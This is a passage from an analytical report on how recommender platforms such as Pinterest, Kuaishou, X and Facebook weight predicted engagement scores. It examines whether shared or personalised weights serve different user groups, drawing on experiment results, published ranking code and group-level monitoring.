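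Another limitation is that the test compared personalised weights with only two static pairs, the production pair and one alternative. A search over shared weights might have found a static pair that matched the personalised system.

When λ is the same for everyone, the platform pursues the same trade-off between saves and views for all users. By Lemma 2.3, if the scores were jointly calibrated and utility depended only on the item shown, the best weights for this shared goal would also be the same for all users. Personalised weights can serve the goal better only if at least one of those conditions fails, which is a more fundamental reason to interpret these gains cautiously.

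At least one does fail here, because the goal covers a whole list of pins but counts only the first save. If a user is almost certain to save something, further saves add nothing, so the system can shift weight to related pins without doing worse on this goal. Errors in the scores could also mean that different weights suit different users. The gain from a single λ is therefore not evidence that Pinterest's users value saves and views differently.

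### Which users gained

In a second experiment, the team let λ differ between three groups of users. Core users had saved something on at least 4 of the last 28 days. Casual users had been active on at least 4 of those days but had saved something on fewer than 4. The third group contained everyone else. The table shows the version that favoured saves most.

| | λ | Saves | Related-pin views | Successful sessions |
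|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core users | 0.28 | −0.09% | −0.30% | +0.02% |
| Casual users | 0.07 | +7.62% | +0.10% | −0.03% |
| Other users | 0.17 | +1.70% | +0.13% | −0.11% |
| All users | | +0.65% | −0.03% | −0.01% |

The 7.62% rise is too large to be explained by noise like that seen among core users, although casual users save less often, so their figures are probably less precise. The rise also fits a pattern across the three versions, in which the effect shrank as the system put less emphasis on saves. In the other two versions, λ for casual users was 0.14 and 0.18, and their saves rose by 3.36% and 1.90% respectively. The small changes in views and successful sessions in the table are much less certain.

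Casual users' saves rose without a measurable loss of related-pin views. If these were the only outcomes that mattered, casual users would be better off no matter how they valued saves relative to views, so the production weights had given them a shortfall, as defined earlier. For core users, the team's offline comparison found only one value of λ that reduced neither outcome, and that value improved neither in the live test. The production weights were already close to the best the system could do for core users.

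The changes for all users imply that core users make roughly four fifths of all saves. A team that tunes one set of weights to raise total saves is therefore tuning mostly for core users, which may explain why the weights suited them better. In the two-job example, the shared weights likewise suited the group that made up 80% of users.

However, the contrast between 7.62% and −0.09% comes partly from the team's choice to push much harder for saves among casual users, with a λ of 0.07 for casual users and 0.28 for core users. The percentages are also relative to how much each cohort saved before. A casual user who saved 10 pins a month would now save about 11, while a core user who saved many times more would save almost the same number as before.

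A rise in saves does not necessarily mean a rise in utility either. Casual users' successful sessions changed by −0.03% in the version with the most saves, but rose by 0.32% in the version where λ was 0.18, so the two metrics favour different versions for these users. The experiment does not show which version they would prefer, and successful sessions, like saves, are a measure of engagement.

The cohorts also differ in their covariates X, which include past activity, so any gap between the cohorts falls in the outer terms of the three-term split. Weights chosen from X, including Pinterest's, are the same for any two users with the same X, so the experiment provides no evidence about gaps between such users.

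### Predicting the live results

The team reports that its offline estimates closely tracked the live results in the test with one λ for everyone, with correlations of 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related-pin views. However, each correlation is based on only three settings, and estimates can correlate highly with live results but still be too large or too small. For one setting, the offline estimate for views was +1.18% and the live result was +0.30%.

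The offline estimates sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong as well. The team kept only settings that looked harmless for both outcomes offline. For users in the third cohort, the offline data predicted that a balanced setting would raise saves by 3.12%, but in the live test their saves fell by 1.42%. A platform that relied on offline estimates to protect a particular group could therefore harm it without noticing, unless it also measured that group's results live.

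### Personalised weights and formulas at Kuaishou

Several teams at Kuaishou have trained models to combine the scores. Most of their tests used a baseline that was already personalised, so they provide little evidence of how much harm shared weights do.

The closest comparison is in an appendix to *xMTF* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A short-video platform had used an automated search to find a single set of weights for all users. It replaced this with reinforcement learning, in which a model chooses weights for each user and learns from what the user does next. Daily watch time rose by 0.414%, with a margin of error of 0.12 percentage points. The shared weights were a stronger baseline than Pinterest's static pair because an algorithm had searched for them. But the new method was also designed to increase watch time over a whole session, so personalisation may not account for the full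 gain.

Cao and colleagues tested the same two methods in a simulator built from public Kuaishou data. When scores were combined as a weighted sum, personalised weights raised total watch time per session by 21%, from 898 to 1,089 seconds. This gain was about 50 times as large as the one in the live test. The two tests used different measures and different users, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on simulations to estimate effect sizes.

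xMTF replaces each weight with a curve. With a single weight, raising the predicted chance of a like from 1% to 2% always adds as much to an item's total as raising it from 10% to 11%. With a curve, the first increase can count for more than the second, and the curve can differ between users. The only restriction is that a higher score must never lower an item's total. In a seven-day test, xMTF raised daily watch time by 0.833%, with a margin of error of 0.11 percentage points. The baseline already gave each user personalised weights, so the gain comes from the more flexible formula.

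Xu and colleagues did compare their learned system with a fixed formula. With 5% of traffic in each arm, likes rose by 5.5%, follows by 2.7%, forwards by 5.0% and comments by 6.4%, all well outside the margins of error. These effects are much larger than Pinterest's. But the system changed both the shape of the formula and the weights, and it used information about each item as well as each user. Xu and colleagues didn't test the new formula without personalisation, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from personalisation. The paper also reports no live result for watch time.

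### Whose preferences the weights express

*GRADE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for product search in Kuaishou's marketplace. For each search, the system sets weights on four scores, which cover clicks, purchases, orders and sales value. During training, it draws 20 candidate sets of weights for a logged search, re-ranks the results with each, and learns to favour the sets that earned an above-average reward.

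The reward has three parts. The first measures how high a set of weights would have placed the products that the user clicked or bought. The second uses the scoring models' predictions in place of actual clicks and purchases, because purchases are rare. The third is higher for weights that fit the team's view of a good balance, such as a large weight on orders, which the paper describes as a primary business objective.

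In a two-week test, the full system raised the click rate by 0.60%, the purchase rate by 1.19% and orders per thousand impressions by 1.78%. All three gains were statistically significant over a baseline formula that already differed coarsely between groups of users. A second version, trained only on what users clicked and bought, raised the click rate by 1.04% but orders by only 0.93%. Both versions choose weights for each search, but their results differed because the platform defined success differently for each.

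Hong and colleagues think the second version overfitted to sparse feedback, and they may be right. But the comparison shows that personalised weights are not necessarily estimates of users' true preferences. In this system, each user's weights are the ones that best achieve the platform's goals for that user, partly constrained by a rule about what the business wants. Such weights could become more personalised while moving further from the user's preferences.

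### Results by demographic group

Neither the Pinterest home-feed study nor any of the four Kuaishou papers reports how its system affected women and men, or younger and older users. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the fourth Kuaishou paper, comes closest because its system uses age and gender as inputs. The system combines the scores for live-stream shopping and learns to rank well for every outcome at once. In a five-day test, it raised purchases by 2.6% and comments by 3.0% compared with another learned combination.

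In offline tests, Xia and colleagues gave the system the hour of each visit, the app version, and the user's age and gender. Removing all four lowered the sum of the AUCs for five outcomes from 3.752 to 3.746, or about 0.001 per outcome. Age and gender therefore added very little to how well the system ranked items for the average user. The paper does not break the results down by age or gender.

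A system that uses gender as an input could in principle show different items to a man and a woman who otherwise look identical to the platform. But this system learns from behaviour, which in the model of Hsu and colleagues does not reveal how the two differ in their preferences, so gender would not lead it to weight their scores differently.

An average gain can also hide losses for some users. In the earlier example with construction workers and nurses, setting the weights by trade raised average utility from 0.440 to 0.444, or about 1%. If a live test reported only the average, this would look like a success comparable to most of those above, and the nurses' losses would not appear.

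A platform that knows its users' age or sex could look for such patterns without running a new experiment. Because these tests assign users at random, comparing the arms within each group is as valid as comparing them overall, though less precise. In a test of Pinterest's size, an effect of 0.11% would probably be too small to detect in a group that makes up a fifth of users.

An analyst could use Pinterest's randomly weighted traffic to estimate how each of the 49 pairs changes saves, views and return visits for women and for men with similar histories, although equal responses would not show that the two groups value a save equally.

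## Observation: what published ranking formulas and group monitoring show

Pinterest disclosed two of its weights, while X, formerly Twitter, has published the code behind its For You feed. Twitter first released its recommendation code in 2023. X published the code of its new algorithm in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and added the new weights in a later release. Outsiders can now check how closely a large live system matches the model of shared weights.

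### X's formula

The feed draws on recent posts by accounts the user follows and on posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere on the network. As X (2026) explains in the notes to its May release, a single transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post. These include liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is

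Σ_k weight_k × P(action k)

with negative weights for actions such as blocking, muting and reporting. This is the serving layer of the theory, with more outcomes than the ten or fewer that Hsu and colleagues consider usual. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, and another reader counted 31 scores in a later release. Even the lower figure is above the 20 settings up to which Frazier recommends Bayesian optimisation.

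The May code did not include the values of the weights. Roberg found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the code referred to more than sixty settings by name, including the weights for likes and reports, but the file defining them was missing. X added the values on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a report on a Russian security news site.

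The weights are constants in a configuration file, and most are the same for every user. The main exception is the weight on a predicted reply, which is normally 5 but rises to 20 if the post is original and its author and the viewer follow each other. The increase does not depend on how much the viewer values replies.

Two invented posts illustrate the formula, whose August weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link.

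| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of copying the link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| Post B | 4% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.22 |

X would rank post B higher. A viewer who wants posts she likes, not debate, would be better off with post A, but she would get the same order as someone with the same history who came to argue. If a mutual follow had written post A, its score would rise to 0.27 and it would rank first for both viewers.

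The site X adds up each post's scores and then adjusts the total. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%, while posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The site may also move one little-seen post by a small account up to about fifteenth place. The viewer then sees about 35 posts. The identity for the utility gap between users with the same value of X still holds after these steps, because it applies to any list the site shows, as long as utility adds up over the posts in the list.

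The theory's "apples-to-apples" comparison, taken literally, requires users with the same covariates. Hardly any two users of X do have the same covariates, because its model combines a lasting learned representation of each user with her recent actions. An auditor would instead have to compare users with similar histories, or users to whom the model gives similar predictions.

The transformer also scores each post without looking at the other candidates. X chose this so that a post's score would not depend on the other posts in its batch and could be stored and reused. But such a score cannot use information in the competing posts' scores. In the example of the morning and evening visits, the model could correct job D's score only by learning from the hour itself.

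### Probabilities and rare actions

X's ranking formula gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it. X's developers added a note on 14 August to explain this, because people had soon begun to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov adds that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

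X says it made the weight large because a rare action would otherwise have no influence on the ranking. In the model of Hsu and colleagues, however, rarity does not justify a larger weight. If a post that a user reports is ten times as bad for her as a post she likes is good, the right ratio is 10, however rarely she reports anything. A ratio of 468 is right only if the reported post is 468 times as bad for her as the liked one is good, or if the prediction serves as a proxy for harm that no other outcome records. X's weights should therefore not be read as its estimate of what users value.

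Large weights also magnify errors. If the model overstates the chance of a report by 0.01 percentage points, the score falls as much as if it had understated the chance of a like by 4.7 percentage points. A small calibration error on a rare action can therefore change one group's feed considerably, and rare actions have the least data for each group.

### Three months of changes

Mick follows X's releases with the help of an AI model in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* and recorded the weights again around the start of December 2026. The last two columns of the table show each weight divided by the weight of a like.

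| Action | Weight, August | Weight, about December | In likes, August | In likes, about December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 | −118 | −83 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

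Only the ratios between weights affect a ranking. Mick describes the latest change as a heavier penalty for "not interested", which is true compared with early November. Compared with August, the penalty is lighter relative to a like but heavier relative to copying the link. X also halved the value of a click relative to a like.

Each change shifted the trade-off for all users at once. If women and men differ in how much they value a click, each change moved the weights either closer to one group's preferences and further from the other's, or further from both, but the code cannot show which.

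The weights had changed before. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the 2023 values as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author then engages with. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets, which is twice the reply weight in the first source. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter said that the weights it had first published dated from before Musk's takeover, and replaced them on GitHub, which probably explains the difference. The NYU article may instead have confused likes with retweets, because 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like.

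By the lower figure, the ranking formula weighted a reply as much as 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026, or 40 if the two users follow each other. Users' own preferences are unlikely to have changed that much, or to depend so sharply on who follows whom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* says that platforms often adjust such weights, so any table of them soon goes out of date.

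### Weights for noisy predictions

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask which weights would serve users best. In their model, a platform ranks two items for one user, who would value one of them more on reflection. The platform predicts several behaviours for each item and adds up the weighted predictions.

Two properties of a behaviour matter to the user. Its value-faithfulness, VF_k, is how much more likely she is to show behaviour k on the better item than on the worse one. Likes usually have more of it than clicks, because people click on bad items too. The second property is the variance of the prediction error, σ_k², which is larger if the model has little data on that behaviour. With weights w_k, the better item comes first with probability

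Φ( Σ_k w_k · VF_k / √(2 · Σ_k w_k² · σ_k²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average lead of the better item, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the error in that lead. The 2 appears because both items' predictions contain errors. The probability is highest when each weight is proportional to

VF_k / σ_k²

If likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.01, while shares have 0.4 and 0.04, the best weights are in the ratio 20 to 10. Likes get twice the weight, although a share is the better sign of value, because the model predicts shares less reliably. These weights put the better item first 97.7% of the time, compared with 95.7% when weighting by value-faithfulness alone.

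In the model, the producers of the two items can also manipulate user behaviour, for example with clickbait titles. Both put in the same effort in equilibrium, so their efforts cancel out and the best weights for the user stay the same. Milli and colleagues note that this result would change if the effort made the items better. Producers, who have to make the effort, are better off when the ranking puts weight on behaviours that are hard to manipulate.

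### A group whose behaviour is harder to predict

The formula in Milli and colleagues' study implies that a group of users may need different weights if the model predicts its behaviour with more noise, even if the group values the same things and behaves in the same way as other groups. This is an inference from the formula, since the study does not compare groups.

Suppose the figures above describe the majority. A minority has the same value-faithfulness for both behaviours and the same variance for likes, but the model was trained on fewer of its shares and predicts them with a variance of 0.16. The minority's best weights are then in the ratio 8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

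| | Better item first, majority | Better item first, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's best weights for everyone | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| Each group's own best weights | 97.7% | 94.3% |

With shared weights, the minority is 8 percentage points behind. More than half of that gap comes from the weights and the rest from the poorer predictions. X's account of its own system suggests how such a difference in noise could arise. According to Antipov, a negative reaction mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly, so the model has fewer people to learn from when someone has unusual habits.

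This is consistent with Lemma 2.3, under which the user's true preferences are the best weights when the scores are jointly calibrated. The predictions here are the truth plus noise, so they are not calibrated. If engineers calibrated the scores jointly within each group, they would pull the noisy share predictions towards the average, and the weights would no longer have to compensate. A platform can therefore correct for the noise in the scores or in the weights, but either correction differs between the groups and is open to the usual objection to using group membership. Comparing AUCs by group could expose the noisier share model, but not the further harm from using the same weights for every group.

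Like other differences in accuracy, this one is part of the outer terms of the three-term split, not the gap between users with the same X.

### Facebook's reactions

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "love", "haha" and "angry", it gave each of them five times the weight of an ordinary like. Milli and colleagues recount that, according to documents leaked later, Facebook's own evidence linked the high weight on "angry" to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. The documents also showed that political parties in the EU felt a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative in their posts.

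To test their formula, Milli and colleagues used data on about 70 million web addresses shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times. They treated the "love" reaction as the standard of value and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they estimated the weights and then used them to rank the next month's most viewed links. They compared the weights from their formula with Facebook's weights and with weights based on value-faithfulness alone.

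The formula's weights produced the most value, more than even weights chosen to target value directly without accounting for noise. The highest-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the formula optimised for neither. The formula put the most weight on "love" and "wow", whereas value-faithfulness alone would have favoured "love" and "like".

This is evidence that prediction noise matters when a platform sets weights, but it is weaker evidence of what readers valued. Milli and colleagues call their definition of value illustrative, and they measure success by a weighted count of reactions. No user saw the new rankings, which would have used the same weights for everyone.

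Facebook released the reaction counts separately by age, gender and political leaning, so an analyst could calculate the value-faithfulness of each reaction for each group, which the study did not do. People in one group may react "angry" to articles they were glad to have read, while people in another may do so to articles they wish they had never seen. In that case, a weight of five would serve the first group and harm the second, even if the model predicted the reaction equally well for both. The analyst would still have to assume that "love" means the same thing in every group, because reaction counts cannot confirm it.

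### Monitoring by group

LinkedIn can check experiments by group using DER, which Friedberg and colleagues designed to help analysts spot tests that make an outcome less evenly spread across groups. An average result cannot show this. DER also covers the whole system, because it measures what happens to users after retrieval, scoring and serving.

Whether the monitor detects a disparity depends on which outcome it counts. Suppose LinkedIn tested a change from job A to job B in the two-job example. Clicks would fall from 60% to 30% in both groups, and applications would rise from 10% to 30% in both. DER would be 1 for both outcomes before and after the change, so the monitor would not flag it. Yet group 1 would lose 0.20 in utility, group 0 would gain 0.10, and the gap would close. If members of group 0 applied for job A only half as often as members of group 1, DER for applications would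 be 0.89 before the change, and an analyst might notice the disparity.

X's new disclosures help authors more than viewers. Alongside the August code, X began a trial of Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their account and posts. X also supplied synthetic data and small configurations for experimenting with the ranking model. Outsiders can therefore calculate a post's score from a set of probabilities, but they cannot see which probabilities the live system gave to women and to men, or what those users then saw.

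### Asking users what they value

X's weights, the Facebook data and DER do not measure each group's true preferences, the α*(g) on which the theory depends. They therefore cannot confirm the difference in preferences between groups that Hsu and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

Surveys could supply part of what is missing, and platforms already run them. Milli and colleagues report that Facebook has asked users how different kinds of engagement relate to what they value. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. Behaviour alone can mislead. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study that found X's feed misreads outrage.

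A platform could ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then compare their answers with how they responded to the post, separately for each group. Suppose women's ratings are on average 0.4 points higher for posts they replied to and 0.1 points higher for posts they liked, while both differences are 0.1 for men. A reply should then count four times as much as a like for women, and the same as a like for men. The platform needs only these ratios to choose each group's weights, and they would stay the same if one group used the rating scale more cautiously, because that would shrink both of its figures by the same proportion.

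They are not enough to calculate a utility gap. If men's ratings vary half as much as women's, we cannot tell from the survey whether men care less about what they see or avoid extreme answers. The ratings also cover only posts that the existing weights selected, unless the platform shows some at random. And a reply may accompany a good post without making it good. The ratios therefore describe how well each action signals value, as in the model of Milli and colleagues, and not necessarily how much people value the action itself.
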